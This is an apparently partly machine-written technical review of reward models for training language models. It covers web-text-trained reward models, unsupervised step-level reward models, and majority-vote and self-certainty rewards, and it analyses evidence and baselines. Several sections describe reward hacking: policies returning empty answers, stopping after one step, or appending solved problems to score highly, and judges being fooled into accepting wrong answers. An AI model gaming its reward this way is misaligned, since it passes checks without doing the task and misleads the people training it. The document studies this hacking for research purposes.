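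−log σ( s(pᵢ, rᵢ) − s(pᵢ, rⱼ) ) + c · ( s(pᵢ, rᵢ)² + s(pᵢ, rⱼ)² )

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. It keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so on easy comparisons it would push the scores apart without limit. The second term prevents this by penalizing large scores. With c = 0.01, the value used in these experiments, the total loss for a comparison with a completely predictable label is lowest when the gap is about 3.4 points.

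The labels are crude. One page in the training data has an exercise on finding the height of a room with a floor of 24 by 48 feet and a space diagonal of 56 feet. The correct answer, 16 feet, appears without any working, followed by similar exercises about cuboids. If the page is split within that list, the "chosen answer" is more exercises, and a model can pick it out by noticing that both halves are about cuboids, without checking any mathematics.

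### Does the score measure correctness?

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, derive the ideal score for this kind of training. When the rejected continuations come from unrelated texts, it is

s*(x, y) = log( P(y | x) / P(y) ) + a constant for each opening x

P(y | x) is the probability of continuation y after opening x, and P(y) is the probability of y in the whole corpus. The score is high when y is much more common after x than elsewhere.

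Suppose that 80% of the passages that follow an opening about cuboids are also about cuboids, compared with 1% of passages in the whole corpus, and that 90% of passages are correct whatever their topic. Correct cuboid passages then make up 72% of what follows the opening and 0.9% of the corpus, while incorrect ones make up 8% and 0.1%. Both kinds are 80 times as common after the opening as in the corpus, so they get the same score.

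Mathematics may be a favourable subject because the opening often determines the answer. "16 feet" should be much more common after the problem about the room than after other problems, while "17 feet" should not be, so the ideal score would be higher for the right number. The cuboid example does not show this because it assumes that errors are equally common everywhere.

But a base model can already estimate both probabilities in the formula from its next-token predictions. A fair test of reward-based scaling would therefore include, as a baseline, a reward computed directly from those estimates, but the reinforcement-learning runs did not include one.

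Li and colleagues found that training with unrelated negatives can fail. They trained a reward model to prefer an image's own caption to captions of other images. It got 99% of its training comparisons right but scored below the untrained network on a benchmark. Training worked better when most rejected captions were altered copies of the right one, for example with a red fence changed to a blue one. A mathematical equivalent would be to change a number or a sign in the true continuation, so that the reward model could not identify the right answer by its topic.

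### Which training choices mattered?

Fan and colleagues tested variations of the method on the base model Llama 3.2 3B, using RewardBench 2. Most prompts in this benchmark have one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores about 25%. With a random scoring layer and no reward training, the model averaged about 26% over five random seeds. The table shows gains in percentage points.

| Version | Mathematics | Safety | Other subsets | Average |
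|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, batch of 32 | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.4 | +7.7 |
| Batch of 16 | +10.7 | +8.3 | +7.7 | +6.7 |
| Batch of 8 | +9.6 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Cuts only between sentences | +4.6 | +1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| A different collection of mathematical pages | +14.2 | +4.4 | +5.1 | +5.3 |
| No penalty on large scores | +16.9 | +5.9 | +8.6 | +6.4 |

Where the text was cut made the largest difference. The full method cuts at a fixed token, usually in the middle of a sentence, and gained 7.7 points on average, compared with 0.8 when cuts came only between sentences. Fan and colleagues think mid-sentence cuts make the wrong continuations harder to rule out. When continuations start with a complete sentence, the first words of a wrong one may reveal a new topic. After a mid-sentence cut, the model has to check more closely what the opening requires. For example, several continuations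 of "so the height of the room is" might begin with a number, but only one number fits.

This explanation is plausible, but a broken sentence can also make the task easier, because many fragments won't fit its grammar. The version that preserved sentences also packed the text into blocks differently, so the cut's position was not the only change.

The table reports peak gains, so the figures in a row can come from different points in training. This is why the average gain in the sentence-preserving row is smaller than the gain in any of the three groups. As with ICM's search, a developer without golden labels couldn't tell where the peak was.

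The starting network mattered a great deal too. These are the scores, in per cent, after training on web text:

| Starting network | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 60.0 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 65.6 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instruction-tuned | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 73.8 | 57.0 |

The best reward model started from an instruction-tuned model. The comparison included no base Qwen model, so the effect of instruction tuning can't be separated from other differences between Qwen and Llama. The Qwen models also scored higher before reward training. Larger batches barely helped them, so the 7B model was trained with batches of 8.

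Fan and colleagues emphasize that all four reward models ranked in the top ten for their size on RewardBench 2. But few models were ranked at each size, and the Llama 3B model came ninth out of 12. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* model built on a Llama 3.2 network of the same size was trained on a large set of curated preferences and scored 74.7%, about twice the Llama 3B model's score. The Llama networks learned something from web text, but they remained far behind a model trained on curated preferences.

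### Picking the best of several answers

In the best-of-N tests, three instruction-tuned Llama policies wrote up to 32 answers to each prompt. The web-trained reward models usually picked better answers as N grew, especially when the policy was larger. The reward model built on Llama 3B gave little or no benefit with the smallest policy, which has a billion parameters, while the one built on Qwen 7B gave much larger gains.

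The Skywork reward models were still better in most settings. The Qwen-based model matched or beat at least one of them in several cases on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and on Toxigen, a test about hateful language. The gap narrowed as the policies became more capable. This may be partly because the choice of reward model matters less when most of a policy's answers are already right.

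The penalty on large scores mattered more here than on the benchmark. On GSM8K with the 8B policy, it raised the gain from 2.8 points to a little over 5, with each reward model at its best N. Accuracy rose with N and then levelled off when the penalty was used, but without it, accuracy peaked at a small N and eventually fell below that of a random choice.

Best-of-N is vulnerable to this because each extra answer is another chance for the reward model to score a bad answer very highly. Dividing every score by the same number wouldn't change which answer wins, so the penalty must have changed how the model ranked some answers, perhaps by limiting how much a few misleading features could add to a score.

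### Reinforcement learning and the untrained control

Of their own reward models, Fan and colleagues used only the Qwen 7B model for reinforcement learning. They trained two instruction-tuned Llama policies with GRPO on the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, the dataset from which MATH500 is drawn. They also trained policies against two Skywork models and against the same Qwen network with a random scoring layer and no reward training. The table shows percentage accuracy on the test problems.

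| Reward model | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Skywork, 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |
| Skywork, 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Qwen 7B, trained on web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Qwen 7B, untrained | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |

The 3B policy's accuracy on MATH rose by 15.2 points with the web-trained reward model, slightly more than with the larger Skywork model. But it also rose by 13.1 points with the untrained network, so training the reward model on web text added only 2.1 points.

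On GSM8K, the untrained network accounted for 2.3 of the 3.4 points that the 3B policy gained. The 8B policy improved much less overall. Reward training added 0.9 points to its accuracy on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K.

It is surprising that the untrained network helped at all, because a random scoring layer has no built-in preference for correct answers. Reversing the sign of every weight gives an equally likely layer that ranks every pair of answers the opposite way. This layer may have happened to favour something useful, such as finishing within the 512-token limit used in training. A policy that learned to do that would get more answers right without reasoning any better. Or the policy may have improved for reasons that don't depend on the ranking, since other researchers have also seen gains from uninformative rewards. Repeating the run with several random layers, and with their signs reversed,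 would help separate these explanations.

The web-trained model beat the untrained one in all four settings, which suggests it learned something useful. The individual gains are less convincing. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so an accuracy near 88% has a 95% margin of error of almost two points from the choice of problems alone. Each figure is also the best test result from five epochs, so the table doesn't show any later decline from reward hacking.

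The abstract says that these reward models "match or exceed" strong supervised baselines of similar size. In reinforcement learning, this holds for some comparisons but not overall. Across the table's eight possible comparisons with a Skywork model, the web-trained model is ahead in four, by 0.1 to 0.4 points, and behind in four, by 1.0 to 2.8 points. On MATH, the 3B Skywork model produced better policies than the web-trained model, which has more than twice as many parameters. The project page, unlike the abstract, describes the Skywork models as stronger overall, especially on MATH.

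Subtracting the untrained network's result gives a rough estimate of how much each reward model's training contributed. Averaged over the four settings, the web-trained model was 1.2 points ahead of the untrained network, the 8B Skywork model 1.6 and the 3B Skywork model 2.2. The Skywork figures are only approximate because those models start from Llama networks and would need their own untrained controls. People and machines together produced Skywork's labels, so none of these runs is a comparison of web text with human judgement alone.

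### Cost, and web text as a first stage

The web-trained model used far less data than competing models. Fan and colleagues compare its 11 million tokens with Skywork's 26 million preference pairs, but tokens and pairs are different units. If Skywork's pairs are about as long as UltraFeedback's, which average about 650 tokens, they contain about 17 billion tokens in total, roughly 1,500 times as many as the web-trained model used.

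Web text is much cheaper than human labels, but it saves little money compared with labels from an existing assistant. Fan and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o could write and judge all 340,000 pairs in UltraFeedback for about $2,170, or less than one cent per pair. Web text's stronger advantage over assistant labels is that it doesn't copy another model's judgements.

Web text may be more useful as preparation for training on other labels than as a replacement for them. In a later version of the paper, Fan and colleagues trained three Llama 3.2 3B models on the same curated preference data. The base model gained 6.5 points on RewardBench 2, the reward model already trained on web text gained 10.4, and the instruction-tuned model gained 13.1. Training on web text first thus produced a larger gain from the curated data than starting from the base model, although the experiment didn't measure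 how many labels the web text could replace.

The extra gain was mostly in safety, which is unexpected for a model trained on mathematical pages. Safety scores rose by 24.4 points after the web stage and by 8.1 without it. Mathematics scores rose only slightly more with the web stage than without it, by 21.4 points against 19.7. On subsets outside mathematics and safety, the web stage made almost no difference. Fan and colleagues suspect that the network forgot some of what it had learned when the training data changed from web text to curated answers. Safety scores also dropped at first, but then rose well above their starting level.

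## Do step-by-step reward models need labelled steps, and which kind is exploited sooner?

Step labels for process reward models are especially expensive, because somebody has to check every line of a solution. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a process reward model without them, using a language model's own judgement of each line. Policies trained against this model did about as well as those trained against a human-supervised one, and took longer to exploit their reward model. However, only a single set of experiments shows this difference in exploitation, and studies of other label-free rewards give reasons to doubt that it holds generally.

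### Scoring one solution

The label for a solution is the position of its first wrong step, since it is unclear what "correct" means for steps that build on a mistake. Suppose a $40 shirt is sold at 25% off, plus 10% tax, and a solution reads:

1. The discount is 25% of $40, or $10.
2. The reduced price is $40 − $10 = $20.
3. The tax is $2, so the total is $22.

Step 2 is wrong, and step 3 is valid arithmetic on the wrong price.

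To test whether the first error is at step j, the method writes "+" after each earlier step and "−" after step j, then gives the marked solution to a language model. It reads off the probability of each mark given the text before it. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of the two marks after a step, rescaled to add up to 1, the score is

S(j) = log p₁⁺ + … + log pⱼ₋₁⁺ + log pⱼ⁻

If the candidate is "no error", every step gets a "+" and the last term drops out. The table uses made-up probabilities of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.60 for a "+" after the three steps.

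| First error | Marks | Probability of the marks | S(j) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | − | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| Step 2 | + − | 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 | −0.41 |
| Step 3 | + + − | 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.114 | −2.17 |
| None | + + + | 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.171 | −1.77 |

The four probabilities add up to 1, so S(j) is the language model's log-probability for position j. Choosing the position with the highest score requires no training. A reward model trained only on these scores would mostly learn to reproduce them, so the method needs another source of improvement.

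### Scoring many solutions together

The method puts about 13 marked solutions into one prompt and averages their scores. The probability of each mark then also depends on the earlier solutions and where their errors are marked. As with labels in ICM, marks that help predict other marks raise the score, but here each mark can only help predict later ones.

Like mutual predictability, the joint score can be very high if every solution gets the same label, here either "wrong from step 1" or "no error". Gadetsky and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when these two labels together make up more than about three quarters of a batch. If all the solutions have six steps and get the same one of these labels, the penalty lowers the score by about 0.49 points per solution, which is equivalent to multiplying the probability of each solution's marks by 0.61. Changing the threshold made no significant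 difference.

The penalty assumes that enough solutions go wrong after the first step. If 90% of the solutions in a batch were correct, it would penalize the correct labels.

The reward model is the same language model with a small set of extra weights and a new output layer. It reads each solution separately and gives a probability to each possible position of the first error. During training, positions are sampled from these probabilities, and the original language model scores them jointly. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring positions more probable. A bonus for uncertainty keeps the predictions from settling too early. With a small bonus, the reward model reached the highest joint scores but became nearly certain of every prediction within 400 updates. With a large bonus, its predictions stayed close to uniform. The researchers chose a value in between by watching the training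 curves, which requires no labels.

Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with 4.25 hours for a supervised version. The finished reward model doesn't need other solutions in its prompt.

### Finding errors and choosing answers

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. The table shows F1 scores, which combine accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. The judge is the same language model, and it chooses the position with the highest S(j) for each solution separately.

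| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| Unsupervised reward model | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |

The gains are largest on the two hardest sets, but the reward model is still wrong more often than right on both. On Omni-MATH, it found the first error in 34% of flawed solutions, compared with 19% for the judge, and recognized only 48% of correct solutions as correct.

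Gadetsky and colleagues attribute the gains to joint scoring because the judge uses the same model and prompt. But the judge also was not trained on the solutions in PRM800K. A reward model trained on S(j) for one solution at a time would be a better control.

The ProcessBench tables don't include a supervised reward model, but Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on PRM800K's human labels in *Stop Summation*. They report an average of 57.5, while the unsupervised model's four scores average 48.4. Although their model has half as many parameters, it started from a network specialized in mathematics, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

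The two kinds of reward model were much closer when choosing between answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight answers to each problem in three mathematics tests, and each reward model picked one. The unsupervised model's picks were right 60.1% of the time on average. A supervised control with the same network and solutions, but with human step labels, scored 60.0%, and eight public supervised models scored between 60.0% and 60.8%.

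This test barely distinguishes between reward models. All ten scored within a point of one another, though a perfect chooser would have scored 69.1%, and the comparison has no random-choice baseline. The unsupervised model clearly helped a weaker policy, Llama 3.2 1B, whose average accuracy rose from 14.6% with one answer to 31.7% with 256 to choose from.

### The overoptimization curve

Reinforcement learning is a harder test because it gives the policy time to learn reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as this happens. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label comparisons instead. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimized policies against the smaller models.

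The stand-in's score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the gain in true quality from reinforcement learning was approximately

d (α − β log d)

and the gain from best-of-N was d (α − βd). The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, for example, reinforcement learning gives its largest gain, 1.48, at a KL divergence of about 55, and the whole gain is gone at about 400. Raising β to 0.25 moves the peak to about 16 and lowers it to 1.01. A slightly less robust reward model can therefore require training to stop much earlier.

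Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced exploitation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, and didn't raise a policy's true quality at a given distance from the starting policy.

In these experiments, every label matched the stand-in's preference, so the curve shows what goes wrong when a reward model learns imperfectly from correct labels. Self-labelling also introduces wrong labels. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found more pronounced exploitation with 25% random label noise, and also with less data. The mistakes in self-made labels follow patterns, which could be worse than random noise, because a policy that learns one pattern can exploit it on many prompts.

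Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extend the theory to the number of comparisons. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

When log M limits the achievable gain, going from 500 comparisons to 5,000 raises that gain by only about 17%. The formula fitted the experiments well, in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels. The theory assumes that the comparisons are the only source of information about quality, so it leaves out the earlier training that unsupervised reward models depend on.

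### Reinforcement learning against step scores

Gadetsky and colleagues trained three Qwen policies with PURE, a method from Cheng and colleagues. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards for the steps, so a policy can gain by writing more steps that score well. If three steps score 0.9, −0.5 and 0.8, another harmless step worth 0.8 raises the sum from 1.2 to 2.0. PURE instead uses approximately the lowest score, which stays at −0.5. When Cheng and colleagues used sums, training collapsed within the first 25 training steps. Summing encouraged policies to write about how to approach a problem without solving it.

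A full run had 532 iterations with 512 answers each, or about 272,000 episodes. This is close to the length of Wen and colleagues' Claude 4 Sonnet runs. The table shows accuracy in per cent, usually averaged over three runs. "Mixed" means the policy also got a verifiable reward on 10% of the problems. An asterisk means at least one run collapsed, so the figure comes from an earlier checkpoint.

| Policy | Reward | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
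|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Verifiable | 70.0 | 26.0 | 33.5 | 43.2 |
| | Supervised* | 74.7 | 27.8 | 35.0 | 45.8 |
| | Supervised, mixed* | 74.4 | 28.7 | 36.3 | 46.5 |
| | Unsupervised | 73.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 | 47.3 |
| | Unsupervised, mixed | 74.3 | 31.5 | 35.8 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifiable | 80.1 | 35.9 | 41.8 | 52.6 |
| | Unsupervised | 82.9 | 37.9 | 42.1 | 54.3 |
| | Unsupervised, mixed | 82.1 | 36.3 | 43.8 | 54.1 |
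| Qwen2.5-7B | Verifiable | 74.1 | 34.2 | 34.8 | 47.7 |
| | Supervised, mixed* | 75.4 | 29.4 | 36.9 | 47.2 |
| | Unsupervised* | 73.2 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 48.6 |
| | Unsupervised, mixed* | 73.2 | 35.8 | 35.7 | 48.2 |

The 1.5B policy trained with the unsupervised reward model scored 1.2 points lower on MATH-500 than the one trained with the supervised control, but 4.0 points higher on Minerva Math and 1.6 higher on OlympiadBench. It also scored about four points higher on average than the policy trained with the verifiable reward. Part of that lead probably comes from a weak baseline, since Cheng and colleagues trained the same policy with a verifiable reward and reached 74.2, 27.9 and 36.0 on the three benchmarks, an average of 46.0, although they reported each run's best checkpoint.

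They also trained the 7B mathematics policy against their own human-supervised reward model. The policy averaged 54.9 on these three tests, compared with 54.3 when trained against the unsupervised reward model. Human step labels can therefore produce equally good policies when training lasts long enough.

Gadetsky and colleagues saved the policy every 50 iterations and evaluated collapsed runs at the last usable checkpoint. This helps the supervised control, because its 1.5B policy scored 74.7 on MATH-500 at that checkpoint but was writing empty or nearly empty answers by the end of training. However, the checkpoint had less training than the finished runs, and the policy might have improved further if it hadn't collapsed.

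Runs that collapsed before the first checkpoint have no score, so the supervised control is missing for the 7B mathematics policy, and one of its mixed runs is missing for the general 7B policy. The table therefore shows how good a policy can be if a developer stops training in time, but leaves out these early collapses. Developers don't need golden labels to know when to stop in these cases, because answers suddenly become much shorter and the KL divergence jumps. A gradual decline in quality would be harder to notice.

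### What the policies exploited

Training against the supervised control collapsed within 50 iterations for the 7B mathematics policy and after several hundred for the 1.5B policy. Neither policy showed signs of exploiting the unsupervised reward model in a full run. The general 7B policy exploited both reward models, the supervised control after about 30 iterations (roughly 15,000 episodes) and the unsupervised model after about 100 (roughly 51,000 episodes). The Haiku assistants in Wen and colleagues' first experiment trained for only 20,000 episodes, too few to show a collapse as late as the one with the unsupervised model.

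The policies also failed in different ways. Those trained against the supervised control wrote nothing or only a blank line, and got a reward of about 0.65. The general 7B policy trained against the unsupervised model wrote one correct opening step and stopped. When asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it said there were two cases, wrote both equations and got a reward of 0.99 without solving either.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the empty answers to these reward models scoring each step using only the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect whether anything follows. The unsupervised model scores steps the same way, which also explains the answers that stop after the opening step. Scoring an answer by its lowest step score probably encourages stopping early too, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. The unsupervised model at least required the opening step to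 be correct, but a policy that never finishes a problem is still useless.

To find the cause of the difference, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third reward model with ordinary supervision, but on labels from the unsupervised model. The general 7B policy exploited this one too, by putting a complete solution into a single long step. It no longer gave empty answers, which suggests that those came from the human labels rather than the training method. This is one test with one policy, and it doesn't show which feature of the human labels was responsible. An easy next step would be to score a set of empty answers with all three reward models before any reinforcement learning.

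The supervised control may also have been unusually fragile. Cheng and colleagues trained a reward model on the same collection of human labels, and it lasted until step 270 with the same 7B mathematics policy. They used half the learning rate, but even if that halved the speed of exploitation, the reward model would have lasted about 135 steps at the full rate. Their reward model also started from a network specialized in mathematics. Human labels therefore don't have to lead to collapse within 50 iterations, although their reward model still failed sooner than the unsupervised one, which lasted all 532.

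Adding some verifiable rewards gave mixed results. In Cheng and colleagues' main experiments, using known answers for 10% of the problems kept training stable. In the later experiments, policies still exploited the supervised control, and in one case the 1.5B policy did so earlier than it had without the verifiable reward. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards, the policy learned to write long, repetitive answers that still passed the check against known answers, and training collapsed within five updates.

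### Are other label-free rewards exploited less?

Other label-free rewards have not been especially robust. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), training a model on an LLM judge's scores without verifiable rewards sometimes led it to write little or nothing.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used language models to judge solutions to GSM8K problems. The judges saw each problem and solution but no reference answer, and stayed fixed during training. The table shows results for a half-billion-parameter policy that started at 33% accuracy.

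| Qwen2.5 judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool, but even the 7B judge didn't make the policy more accurate. It accepted one solution from a larger policy in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. That larger policy gained 5.4 points when known answers were used as the reward, so the judges were probably the reason it hadn't improved with them. The small policy made no clear gain even with known answers. Wang also used no KL penalty, and its absence would have made it easier for the policies to drift.

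Accuracy here never clearly rose before it fell, unlike in Gao and colleagues' curve. The judges accepted many wrong answers from the start, and the policies learned to write more wrong answers that the judges would accept.

Judges can be harder to fool when they have to do more work before scoring. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that a judge's false-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012 when it had to produce its own answer before seeing the candidate's. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies gained reward faster when trained against small judges that didn't reason than against small judges that did. But by the end of training, a much larger judge rated the policies trained with non-reasoning judges very low. Its ratings of the policies trained with reasoning judges peaked higher and declined less. Reward rose faster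 for the worse policies here, which is another reason to be cautious about the 2.5-fold speed-up on chat in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

A policy's own confidence or its agreement with itself can also serve as a reward. The policy can exploit these rewards more directly, by giving the same answer every time. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance rose and then fell with every such method tested, and that the starting model largely determined when the fall came. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports lasting gains only when models specialized in mathematics learned from majority votes. The unsupervised process reward model also held up with both mathematics policies and failed with the general one, so its robustness may depend partly on the policy.

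None of these studies includes a matched reward model trained on human labels, so they can't show which kind policies exploit sooner. Accuracy on ordinary solutions isn't enough to tell either. Wang found that judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were exploited less severely, but Cheng and colleagues' reward model scored about nine points higher on ProcessBench than the unsupervised one and still failed earlier. ProcessBench contains real attempts at solving problems, whereas the answers that exploited these reward models were empty or stopped after one step.

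## Can votes, confidence or tests replace a reward model in mathematics and code?

In mathematics and code, verifiable rewards can replace a learned reward model, and training sometimes doesn't need known answers either. The reward can instead come from a vote among the policy's own answers, from the policy's confidence, or from tests that a model writes for the code. Votes and confidence work about as well as known answers at first, but long training with them on many problems makes the policy worse.

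### Voting on the answer

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained policies on a test's own questions without using the answers, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. The policy writes 64 answers to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. GRPO then trains on 32 of the 64, with a reward of 1 for answers that match the label and 0 for the rest. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after training. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

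| Policy | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes produced nearly the same curve on MATH-500 as training it on the true answers to the same questions. A policy can also end up better than the vote that first trained it, because the labels come from a new vote at every step and improve as the policy does. On AMC, single answers from the trained 1.5-billion-parameter version scored more than 20 points higher than the starting model's majority vote over 16 answers.

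### How a wrong majority wins

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, and the policy's eight answers are 15, 15, 15, 12, 12, 9, 20 and 7. The vote makes 15 the label, so GRPO gives each 15 an advantage of +1.29 and every other answer −0.77, including the two correct ones. If the label were the known answer instead, each 12 would get +1.73 and every other answer −0.58.

He and colleagues, in their study of label-free rewards, work out where this leads. If training on one vote continued until nothing changed, with a KL penalty of strength β towards the policy that cast the vote, the winning answer's probability p would become

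p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The starting values in the table are the shares among the eight answers. β is 1 to keep the steps small, and each round uses a new vote.

| Round | 15 (wins the vote) | 12 (correct) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 62% | 15% | 23% |
| 2 | 82% | 7% | 11% |
| 3 | 92% | 3% | 5% |

A real update moves in the same direction, but only part of the way. He and colleagues prove that if the first winning answer keeps winning and every update makes it more probable, the policy eventually gives only that answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop and a method meant to break it, which uses a tool to check answers before they count.

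More votes help only sometimes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong label. The answers may be an unlucky sample from a policy that usually answers correctly, and a larger sample would correct that. But if the policy prefers a wrong answer, a larger sample makes the wrong label more likely. For example, with two possible answers and a 60% chance of the wrong one on each vote, the majority is wrong 73% of the time with 9 votes and about 95% of the time with 65.

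Zuo and colleagues explain why training still worked on AIME 2024, where only 37% of the labels chosen by vote were right at the start. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that, even when the label was wrong, most of them differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0. Overall, 92% of the rewards were right.

That figure overstates how useful the rewards were. Suppose the eight answers to a problem are 15, 15, 9, 20, 7, 31, 4 and 18, all of them wrong. The vote rewards the two 15s and gives the other six answers 0, so six of the eight rewards are right. Rewards based on the known answer would all be 0, and GRPO would change nothing. With the vote, GRPO makes 15 more probable. The harm is limited when answers are this scattered, because 15 starts with a small share of them, but the policy can't learn the correct answer from a problem like this.

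### Confidence as a reward

A vote needs short answers that a program can compare, while a confidence reward works on any text. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, scored each answer by its self-certainty, the average over its tokens of

−(1/V) Σⱼ log(V · pⱼ)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and pⱼ is the probability that the policy gives to token j as the next one. This is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the policy's prediction. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities score 0, probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% score 0.43, and probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% score 2.08.

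They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 7,500 problems from MATH and varied only the reward. The table shows percentage accuracy after ten training steps (about 9,000 episodes) and at the end of training.

| Reward | MATH-500, step 10 | MATH-500, end | GSM8K, step 10 | GSM8K, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.4 | 54.4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Known answers | 59.6 | 63.6 | 75.8 | 82.6 |
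| Majority vote | – | 63.6 | – | 82.0 |
| Self-certainty | 61.8 | 61.2 | 81.1 | 79.2 |

Training with votes worked as well as training with known answers. Self-certainty was ahead after ten steps, but it brought no further gain and ended behind. The differences are small for tests of this size, but in Wen and colleagues' second experiment, the policy trained against the unsupervised reward model also lost an early lead.

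The results depend on which version of the policy measures confidence. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model, the policy learned at around step 100 to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. The frozen copy was very confident about that part, so the score rose while accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current policy scored its own answers. But *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that self-certainty also collapsed in longer runs by other groups. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) tries to make the gains last by comparing answers at several ranked levels of certainty instead of averaging over all tokens.

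### Why longer training collapses

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems with each of five label-free rewards. Early on, training with votes matched or beat training with known answers on three competition tests. Later, the model increasingly agreed with its own vote while its accuracy fell. They tuned the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers per problem, but accuracy still declined under nearly every setting. With the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data.

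The rewards failed in different ways. One was the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks with every added token, so the policy learned to write very short answers. Two others were higher when average uncertainty per token was lower, so the policy learned to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly when the reward was votes or self-certainty.

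Training mostly made the policy favour its existing answers more strongly. In separate runs on 25 problems, its top answer changed between right and wrong in only three. Yet this greater certainty can improve its answers to other problems. He et al. also trained on six problems, one at a time, where the reward mostly favoured a wrong answer, and the policy still learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong.

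Whether training collapsed depended on the number of training problems. Over 600 steps, training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. This helps explain Zuo and colleagues' good results on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Those results therefore provide little evidence about whether votes can replace a reward model on a large training set.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. Some changes to a network affect one problem's answer, while others push the answers to all problems the same way, for example towards a favourite number. With N problems, each problem's own preference gets only 1/N of the training signal, but every problem contributes to the common push. A larger training set therefore gives a small common bias more time to grow before the individual answers settle. In Ding's simplified model, collapse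 begins when the number of problems reaches about

ln(1/δ) / (λ² G)

where δ is the size of the initial bias, λ is how strongly the common push moves each answer, and G is larger when the policy starts out less certain. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter. The policy ends up giving the same answer to every problem, which wins every vote.

When Ding removed the shared direction from a small transformer, the collapse disappeared, and when Ding restored the direction, the collapse returned. This supports the mechanism, but the theory is not yet useful for predicting collapse in practice, because its forecasts for the transformer were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

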